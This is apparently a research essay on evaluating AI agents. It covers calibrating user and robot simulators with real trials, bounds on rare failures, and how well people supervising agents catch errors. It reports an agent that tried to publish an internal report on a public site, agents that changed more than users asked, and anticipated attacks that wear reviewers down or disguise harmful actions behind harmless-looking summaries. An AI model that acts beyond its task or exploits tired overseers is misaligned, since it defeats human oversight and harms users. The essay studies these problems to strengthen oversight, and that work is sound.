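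In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether simulators can adapt to a different agent. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes. Some conversations were with a helpful agent and others with one that misread keywords, went off topic and searched badly, but the participants did not know this. After each shopping task, participants reviewed the conversation and rated how satisfied or frustrated they had felt at each turn.

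The researchers gave two simulators data only from conversations with the helpful agent, then had them talk to the unhelpful one. One was a fine-tuned model, and the other received three similar human conversations as examples at each turn. Both showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as the human shoppers had. Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in *ConvApparel*, Google's own account of the work, that a third simulator, which had only written instructions, largely stayed polite and patient.

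This is encouraging evidence that real data can help a simulator reproduce reactions it has not seen. But the evidence covers only one kind of bad agent, and a language model judged how frustrated the simulated shoppers were. An agent that is fluent but wrong about the refund policy might provoke quite different reactions.

### When the simulator and its judge share errors

Meshi and colleagues also trained a detector to tell human conversations from simulated ones. It gave the simulated conversations an average score of 0.004, where 1 means certainly human. A simple program using only words and word pairs was 92% accurate, so much of the difference was in wording. Such differences may have little effect on whether a shopper finds the right shoes.

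A detector trained on only one simulator can be badly misleading. Meshi and colleagues trained one on human conversations and those of the instruction-only simulator. It gave the fine-tuned simulator an average score of 0.963, so a developer using only this detector would have concluded that the fine-tuned simulator was almost perfectly human. The detector had learned to recognise the instruction-only simulator's patterns, and the fine-tuned simulator had different ones.

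Agreement between judges can mislead in the same way. A language model's estimates of shoppers' satisfaction had a correlation of 0.58 with those of people who read the conversations afterwards, but only 0.17 with the shoppers' own ratings. The human readers' estimates did no better, with a correlation of 0.16 with the shoppers' ratings. The model and the readers agreed largely because they relied on the same visible signs, which were only weakly related to how the shoppers felt.

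RealUserSim's fidelity test is vulnerable to this problem because GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played both sides of the conversation and judged the result. If GPT-4o misses a habit that makes people hard to help, the profile will omit it and the judge may not detect the omission. A simulator can score well on a test that shares its definition of realism and still give an inaccurate success rate for the agent. PPol, another method for generating simulated customers, was optimised with a list of behavioural features and scored highest on a realism test that uses the same list. But with Gemini as the customer, its error in the agent's success rate was 34 points, compared with 21 for the same model with no profile.

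Using a different model as the judge helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Suh and colleagues used separate judges for training and evaluation, then asked people for their preferences, which did not depend on any of those models. If a simulator is meant to compare agents, people also need to try several agents, including some that did not contribute to its training data. Kantharuban and Mueller acknowledge that they have not done this, so CUE might still rank several agents in the wrong order even where it predicts one agent's success more accurately.

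## How many real trials are needed before a simulated result can be trusted?

Even after calibrating a simulator on real data, developers have to run the agent on the real task to find out how accurate the simulator's next score will be. A few real trials leave a wide margin of error. If a robot arm succeeds in 15 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 51% to 91%. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that robotics researchers often report success rates from only 20 to 40 trials, because someone has to set up each trial, record the result and reset the equipment.

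Simulated trials cost almost nothing, so developers would like to use a few real trials to correct the results of thousands of simulated ones. This can work for estimating an average success rate if the simulator is good enough. It works badly for rare failures, which can require tens of thousands of real trials.

### Correcting simulated results with paired trials

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of checked cases to correct a large set of cheap predictions. For example, astronomers can classify some galaxies by eye, have a computer-vision model classify many more, and use the overlap to estimate the model's error. Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, applies the same idea to robots, with simulated runs as the predictions. The developer runs n paired trials and N further simulations, and calculates:

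estimated real success = average simulated result over the N further runs + average of (real result − simulated result) over the n pairs

Each result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The second average measures how far the simulator overstates or understates success, so adding it cancels that error on average, however large the error is.

Suppose an arm has two tasks, opening a drawer and inserting a peg. On each task it succeeds in 85% of 10,000 simulations, and the developer also runs 100 paired trials:

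| | Drawer | Peg |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeed in both | 60 | 73 |
| Only in simulation | 25 | 12 |
| Only in reality | 5 | 2 |
| In neither | 10 | 13 |
| Estimated real success | 65% | 75% |
| Standard error with the simulator | 5.1 points | 3.6 points |
| Standard error of the real trials alone | 4.8 points | 4.3 points |

For the drawer, the average difference is (5 − 25)/100, or −20 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 85% to 65%. For the peg, it is (2 − 12)/100, or −10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 85% to 75%.

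The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side. Here it is:

√(variance of the differences / n + variance of the simulated results / N)

For the drawer, the difference is −1 in 25 pairs, +1 in 5 and 0 in the other 70. The average squared difference is 0.30, and subtracting the square of the average difference, 0.04, leaves a variance of 0.26. Dividing by the 100 pairs gives 0.0026, and the 10,000 simulations add only about 0.00001. The standard error is the square root of the total, 5.1 points. The real trials alone have a variance of 0.65 × 0.35 and a standard error of 4.8 points, so the developer would estimate drawer opening more precisely by ignoring the simulator.

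For the peg, a developer needs 100 real trials with the simulator, or about 143 without it, to reach a standard error of 3.6 points.

### Why the simulator has to be right case by case

The drawer simulator is useless because it predicts individual attempts badly. Its optimism is not the cause, because the formula removes any constant error.

A simulator can match the real success rate exactly and still not make the estimate more precise. Suppose the arm succeeds 85% of the time in both simulation and reality, but 15 of the 100 pairs succeed only in simulation and another 15 only in reality. The average difference is zero, but using the simulator gives a standard error of 5.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the real trials alone. Now suppose 25 pairs succeed only in simulation and none only in reality. This simulator overstates success by 25 points, but it lowers the standard error from 4.9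 to 4.3 because every failure in simulation is also a failure in reality.

According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), when real trials are few compared with simulations, the simulator helps only if the variance of its results is less than twice their covariance with the real results. For successes and failures, the covariance is the share of pairs that succeed both in simulation and in reality, minus the product of the two success rates. The simulated variance is 0.128 on both tasks. Twice the covariance is 0.095 for the drawer and 0.185 for the peg, so only the peg meets the condition.

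A simulator can rank policies correctly, as SIMPLER largely did, without passing this test, because a ranking depends on each policy's average and not on which attempts fail. User simulators may also do poorly on this test. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, simulated customers made some tasks look too hard and others too easy, so adding thousands of simulated conversations could make an estimate less precise.

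Developers can also give the simulator partial weight. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the simulated results by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means ignoring them. For the drawer, the best weight is about 0.37, which reduces the standard error to 4.6 points, slightly lower than with the real trials alone. In the paper's experiments, the weighted method was essentially never worse than either using the predictions in full or ignoring them.

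That reassurance is weaker when there are few real trials, because the developer has to estimate the weight from the same few pairs. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated how strongly the predictions must correlate with real results to make up for this. If the results follow a bell curve, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. That is 0.10 for 100 pairs and 0.24 for 20. Successes and failures don't follow a bell curve, so this is a rough guide. The drawer simulator's correlation is 0.28, so it would barely be worth using with 20 pairs.

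Mani and colleagues also found that the usual confidence interval for the weighted method is always narrower than the interval from real data alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. In a test on protein data with 20 labelled examples, the narrower interval contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the interval from real data alone. They recommend splitting the pairs in half and using each half to set the weight for the other. This gives intervals that contain the true value as often as they should, but raises the required correlation for 20 pairs to about 0.35.

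### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim by evaluating two policies on a robot arm with about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and placed it in the simulator in the same position as the real one. One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate from 200 demonstrations, and they tested it on the same task with other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. They gave a run partial credit if the robot grasped the object.

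They compared the width of SureSim's 90% confidence intervals, using 60 pairs, with intervals from real trials alone:

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, many objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

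In the last test, π0's real score averaged 98%, so the simulator had almost no variation to predict. Simulation therefore did not reduce the number of real trials needed for the most reliable agent, which is the one a developer is most likely to release.

To get these savings, Badithela and colleagues had to use the same random seed for the robot's policy in both settings. They also had to average each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions, because a single simulated success or failure is a noisy prediction. Running more simulations helped much less. In the test with four starting positions, the interval stopped shrinking after about 500 further simulations, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

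The variances in the table would suggest savings of about 48% and 35%. SureSim probably saves less because its intervals are guaranteed for any number of trials, and combining real and simulated results widens the range of values that the guarantee must allow for. A developer who accepted an approximate interval might save more but would risk overconfidence.

Small studies can also make the method look better than it is. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a robot grasp a letter-shaped block. They ran three sets of 20 paired trials, plus 1,000 further simulations. For the policy π0.5, the real trials in the three sets gave 75%, 55% and 75%, while the estimates combining real and simulated results were 70%, 66% and 71%. A separate set of 300 real trials, used as the reference, gave 65%.

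The combined estimates vary much less across the three sets, but this is weak evidence that the simulator helped. Of the 60 pairs, 7 succeeded only in simulation and 12 only in reality. By the formula above, a combined estimate from 20 such pairs has a standard error of about 12.5 points, compared with 10.4 for the real trials alone. Three sets are too few to outweigh that calculation.

### How developers have to choose the pairs

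The formula assumes that the developer chose the pairs at random from the same range of cases as the further simulations. If staff run the real trials on whichever objects are easiest to reset, the pairs measure the simulator's error only on those objects, and the correction may be wrong for the rest.

Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this condition, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. Their additional simulations used objects from a public library, excluding those with no counterpart among the real objects. In the test of π0 with four starting positions, the simulated score averaged 82.0% on models of the real objects and 77.2% on the library objects. The formula then gives an estimate of about 78%, although the real trials averaged 82.5%. If the library objects are harder, the 78% estimate is for a harder task than the one the robot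 performed in the real trials.

A developer sometimes has good reason to test certain cases more often. Suppose an agent succeeds with 40% of the customers in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and with 60% of everyone else. If the developer uses half of the trials on that group to measure it properly, the plain average is 50%. Weighting each group by its real share gives the correct figure, 58%. Song and colleagues describe versions of prediction-powered inference that apply such weights, but they require every kind of case to have some chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct for customers whom the developer never recruited.

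The simulator must also be independent of the pairs used to measure its error. If a developer adjusted friction until the simulator reproduced 100 real trials, then measured its error on the same trials, the differences would look unusually small and the interval would be too narrow. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and found in a study of house prices that it made the intervals contain the true value less often than they should. The developer can avoid it by measuring error on real trials that were kept out of calibration. Song and colleagues consider independence and random selection largely untestable afterwards, so developers have to ensure both when they design the test.

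### Rare failures

An agent with a high average success rate may still cause a serious accident once in several thousand runs. If it fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

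A hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If a single failure occurs in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs roughly 47,000 trials to support the same claim. If a person at a help desk spent five minutes checking each conversation, 30,000 conversations would take 2,500 hours.

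Simulation cannot reduce this number much. Even if the simulator and reality agree in all n paired trials, false clearances could still occur at a rate of up to about 3/n, and further simulations do nothing to lower that limit. The table shows roughly how many real trials a developer needs for different claims at 95% confidence, for a task with a 75% success rate in the first two rows and for an agent that never fails during testing in the last two:

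| Claim | Real trials alone | With the peg simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate known to within 10 points | 72 | 50 |
| Success rate known to within 5 points | 288 | 200 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 300 | 300 |
| Failure rate below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Simulators are more useful for finding rare failures than for estimating how often they occur. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on agents in the physical world, describes how Google's Gemini Robotics team searched for unsafe behaviour inside a learned video model and then reproduced what it found on the real robot. Each failure found this way gives the developer something definite to fix. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, because the video model may be unable to produce the failure that matters.

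Even 30,000 real trials may provide less evidence than they appear to. If one arm inserts pegs from the same batch all week, the trials reveal little about a worn gripper or another supplier's pegs. The trials also count for only one version of the agent. TIDE, the system that releases a new robot policy after every five successful runs, would never collect 30,000 trials of any version. The developer also has to fix the number of trials in advance, because checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good makes the bound too low.

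### False clearances in a smart home

Averages can also hide brief failures. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a smart-home simulator with a real home to look for such failures. It measures *false-clearance risk*, the share of cases passing in the simulator that fail in reality. In the invented example above, this risk is 29% (25 out of 85) for the drawer and 14% (12 out of 85) for the peg.

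In the main light test, a fixed list of commands switched real lights on and off 240 times. All 240 trials passed in the simulator. The researchers then checked the real home in four ways:

| Check | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| Whether the change had registered when the command returned | 240 |
| The light's state in the software after a short, set delay | 20 |
| The light itself, on camera, after a short, set delay | 42 |
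| The light after it had settled | 0 |

The camera recorded 42 failures, a false-clearance risk of 17.5%, and all lasted less than a second. At delays of up to a quarter of a second, they occurred only after commands to switch a light off. The software's records showed the wrong state in only 20 trials, so in at least 22 trials the software reported success while the light was in the wrong state. A developer who checked only the software's records, or looked at the light only after it had settled, would have missed these failures.

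Zhan and colleagues call the camera a *witness*, meaning an instrument that observes the outcome independently of the software under test. Because a witness can also be wrong, they tested the camera before each session by recording each light on and off. The difference in brightness had to exceed a fixed minimum and be at least 20 times the random variation between frames. They discarded two early sessions that failed such checks, one at dusk, when the camera could not separate neighbouring lights, and one at midday, when daylight washed out the contrast. Within a valid session, they counted missing evidence as an abstention, never as a pass.

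They also replayed 160 of the trials in a second simulator, which agreed with the original on every trial that both could evaluate. The second simulator's clock moved in steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not evaluate the 40 trials with the shortest delay. Requiring a pass from both simulators lowered the false-clearance risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because those 40 trials dropped out. On the rest, both simulators missed the same failures, much as a simulated customer and the model judging it can miss the same problem.

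For each kind of case, the audit ends in one of three verdicts:

- **Clear:** the real evidence supports the simulator's pass.
- **Abstain:** no qualified evidence is available, for example because the camera cannot distinguish on from off.
- **Escalate:** cases that passed in the simulator have failed in reality, so someone has to investigate before deployment.

Real trials on some cases can help predict failures on others. Zhan and colleagues estimated the risk for each combination of check, command and type of device connection, then fixed their predictions before testing a new set-up in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. In all eleven sessions, their predictions were more accurate than a simpler baseline that ignored which property it was predicting. But in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting, a table of each device's measured delays was more accurate than their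 predictions. Measuring the particular device may therefore be enough when conditions stay the same.

A language-model agent may choose different actions in the simulator and in the home, in which case the two runs no longer form a proper pair. One agent took the matching actions in only 23 of 32 physical trials, while another, with a different design, did so in all 32. In a separate test, changing the model and the software that served it raised one agent's share of matching runs to 100%. A developer who discards mismatched runs should report how many there were, because an agent may be more likely to fail when it departs from the expected actions.

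These results come mainly from one home and a few harmless devices. At two other sites, every check that the researchers could complete passed, because the devices there confirmed a change before the software reported it. The cameras at those sites were not suited to measuring sub-second timing, so brief failures may have gone undetected. The 17.5% figure therefore applies to certain lights at certain delays more than to smart homes in general. An extra tenth of a second of light is harmless, but a similar delay could matter with a heater or a power tool. The experiment did not measure how often such a delay would occur with those devices.

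The trials also overlap heavily in what they test. Six of the eight controlled sessions produced exactly the same pattern of results across their 12 trials. By the rule of three, 0 settled failures in 240 trials would give an upper bound of 1.25% on the rate of such failures, but only for similar commands in that home. Zhan and colleagues warn that repeated trials on one deployment are not independent deployments.

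### What people have to decide

Before running trials, a person has to decide which cases represent the real task. For a kitchen robot, that means choosing the objects, positions and lighting. For a help desk, it means recruiting customers who differ in age, dialect and patience, including some without an order number. Past records are a natural starting point, but they leave out customers who gave up before contacting the shop.

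How people define success can also change which agent looks best. Xu and colleagues scored the same simulated runs twice, first accepting any stable grasp and then only a grasp of the part named in the instruction. Under the stricter rule, the policy DP3 fell from 95% to 75% and π0.5 fell from 92% to 80%, which reversed their order. SureSim's tests gave half a point or more for a grasp without a successful placement, so an average score of 82% does not mean that the robot finished the job 82% of the time.

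The definition of success should also specify when a task counts as complete. A help-desk agent's command may return successfully before the order database changes, and the database may record a refund before the payment provider sends the money. Someone who understands the business has to decide which of these events counts as success and find evidence that it happened, such as the provider's own records.

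The reviewer who judges the outcomes should ideally not know whether a case passed in the simulator, since knowing could influence a close decision. The reviewer's mistakes also weaken the bound from the rule of three. If a reviewer notices only 80% of failures, 30,000 apparently clean trials support a bound of 1 in 8,000, and the developer needs 37,500 to reach 1 in 10,000. This correction is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer misses failures at random, but reviewers are more likely to miss failures where the result looks plausible.

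A language model can take over some of the judging. Song and colleagues suggest using prediction-powered inference here too, with people rating a small random sample of conversations and a model rating all of them. The human ratings are used to correct the model's average error. But if the customers were simulated, the corrected score still describes how the agent does with simulated customers. Estimating its success with real customers requires people to play the customer in some of the trials, as well as judge them.

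According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, most results for agents that control robots by writing code come from simulation alone, and reports should state whether any paired real trials were run and how many.

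## Does a person supervising a deployed agent catch its failures?

Few developers will run 30,000 real trials, so some failures that never occurred in the simulator will first appear after release, when someone has to notice them. In recent experiments, people supervising agents missed most of the errors that researchers had planted. They did worst when the agent asked permission for each action, which is a very common arrangement.

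### Four ways to supervise an agent

A supervisor at a help desk can work in four ways:

- They can approve each action. The agent pauses before it issues a refund, and nothing happens until the supervisor agrees.
- They can watch and interrupt. The agent works without pausing, and the supervisor follows the conversations and steps in when one goes wrong.
- They can answer the agent's questions. The agent decides when it needs help, for instance because the refund rules don't cover a damaged gift.
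- They can review finished work. The supervisor reads the conversation and the order records afterwards and corrects whatever is still correctable.

Products often combine several safeguards. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences and requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It also refuses some high-risk tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that software developers do a good deal of oversight before the agent starts, by setting limits and drafting a plan with it.

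Each kind of supervision misses some failures. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command. Someone who approves commands one at a time may not see their combined effect. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that did more than asked without exceeding their permissions. Someone who reviews finished work may find a mistaken payment only after the customer has received it.

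### Automation bias, vigilance and skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. A machine takes over the routine work, and the operator monitors it and takes control when it fails. But an operator who no longer does the work loses practice at it and knows less about what is happening when the machine fails. As the machine improves, the operator becomes less prepared for the few difficult cases that remain.

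Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw together several effects that work at different speeds. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect the first decision. Vigilance fades during a session with little to correct, and skill fades over months or years without practice.

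The evidence for skill loss comes mainly from other occupations. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study of declining fine-motor flying skills among airline pilots and an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. For people who supervise agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on self-reports and on studies of chatbot users. In one small experiment with 36 programmers, those who often delegated work to agents were neither better nor worse at finding an agent's mistakes than those who rarely did. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill, and agents had not been in use long enough for the result to show much about the next ten years.

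Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train on approvals as a sign of success, a tired supervisor's approvals will reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. This would unintentionally make the next version of the agent harder to supervise. They present this as a risk and have not observed it, but the mechanism is familiar from simulators, where training favours whatever the scoring process misses.

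### A test of permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most of its individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an experiment that compared auto mode with asking the user for permission.

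A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. The automated check judged the same commands:

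| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the 1,053 commands and the check stopped 89.0%. If both had to approve a command before it could run, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

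The gain is small partly because the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. Testers stopped 15% of the commands the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the check, but they stopped only 6. A person who saw only a few prompts might do better than testers who had to approve everything, but the experiment did not test this.

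The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but it may account for only part of the fall, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the 13.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to support a change it was making to it. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also did not report how often the check blocked harmless commands in this test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But even if having something to lose tripled the human rate, it would still be less than half the check's rate.

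Data from real work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

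Independent studies also find that people pay little attention to permission prompts. Of the 16 users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge.

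Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not necessarily careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not significant. Reviewing the code afterward can miss the resulting harm, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

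An attacker could exploit tired reviewers. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks that would wear people down with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Commands and plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. These rates could differ even if users reviewed both equally carefully. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another. To compare how carefully users review each, we would need to know how many of the bad commands and bad plans they reject. The tester study gives this figure for commands, but Anthropic gives no equivalent for plans.

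Human judgement is probably more useful at the planning stage, partly because people can better see what they are approving. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that approvals of single commands, the most common kind in real products, come with the least information. A plan is usually in plain language, so the user can compare it with what they wanted.

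The other reason is that only the user knows what they wanted. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% that it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. An automated check can recognise a command that deletes a database, but it is less able to tell that the user wanted a smaller change.

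So it makes sense for people to decide on the goal, plan and limits, and for an automated check to screen routine commands. At the help desk, the supervisor would set the refund rules and decide on unusually large refunds, but not approve every search of the order database.

Approving an agent's plan is not enough, because agents also take steps that weren't in the plan. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. No reviewer could have caught this in the plan, because the agent came up with it only after the upload failed. An automated check blocked the attempt. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is sensible if such changes are rare enough for the reviewer to take each one seriously.

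### Interrupting the agent and answering its questions

People change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an analysis of millions of interactions with Anthropic's agents, which the company published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

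Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible and fairly reassuring, but other explanations also fit. People who had bad experiences may have stopped using the agent before they reached 750 sessions, and experienced users may attempt longer tasks, which give them more occasions to interrupt.

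More interruptions don't necessarily mean more errors caught. In 32% of cases, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. A count of interruptions also leaves out the errors that people didn't stop. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that robot operators tend to step in when progress stalls. People may therefore fail to interrupt an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing.

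The survey by Wu and colleagues found little sign that people supervise agents more closely when they give them more autonomy. It compared how much autonomy developers allowed in 11 activities with how often those developers approved seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who allowed more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. More autonomy was not associated with greater use of safeguards in any of the 110 combinations tested. The survey relies on self-reports, whereas Anthropic's logs record behavior. But the logs count only interruptions, so the two findings can both be true.

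Supervision is less demanding when the agent asks questions, because they direct attention to a particular decision. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of its stops it offers a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asks about a vague or incomplete request. People seem to want an agent to stop and ask. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

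Supervision that relies on the agent to ask for help can miss failures, because the agent asks only when it recognises that it is unsure, and a simulator can train it to be sure of the wrong things. For example, an agent that has practised with simulated customers who always give the correct order number has had no reason to question one. When a real customer gives the wrong number, it may refund the wrong order without asking.

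### Reviewing finished work

People reviewing an agent's finished work still miss a lot, even though they can take their time and see the whole result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent that works in a web browser. One task was to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer.

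Another participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and believed it, although the cart contained only two. As in the smart-home tests, a reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the system under review.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the checks provided, and participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. When they missed a defect and rated their confidence, their rating was 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor sign that the work is sound.

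The misses did not come from a lack of activity. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the minimum:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. They missed more defects when choosing what to test than at any other stage. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. To think of that test, a reviewer has to consider how the code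 could be wrong.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the agent had obviously failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive. If the pattern holds up, supervisors of good agents will probably be less alert when a failure comes, because they see long runs of correct work between failures.

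The tasks were short and artificial, and participants fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. The 39% is an average over this one set of defects, so it can't be applied to other jobs.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of regulated products. A shop's help-desk agent would probably not qualify. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be in a position to:

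- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

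The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

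The best argument for Article 14 is that it makes oversight partly the provider's responsibility. Mitchell and colleagues complain that the burden now falls almost entirely on users, and that companies tell them to double-check the output without giving them the means to do so. The power to stop a system and reverse its output is also valuable, even if the supervisor is rarely the first to spot a failure. A customer's complaint or an automated alarm may reveal the failure, and someone then needs the authority and controls to act.

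The argument against relying on Article 14 is that it requires people to be able to oversee a system but sets no standard for how many failures they must catch. A company could provide training, a clear display and a stop button, and still have a supervisor who misses six dangerous actions in seven. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from an association of privacy professionals, quotes a warning that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying once someone is looking. But Article 14 is one of several requirements the Act sets for high-risk systems, and it directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after the other requirements have been met.

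The duty to make people aware of automation bias looks especially weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that the law divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and those that deploy them. There is also little sign that awareness helps. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of developers who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents. Knowing about incidents evidently does not make people review actions more carefully, though it probably does not cause the lax review either.

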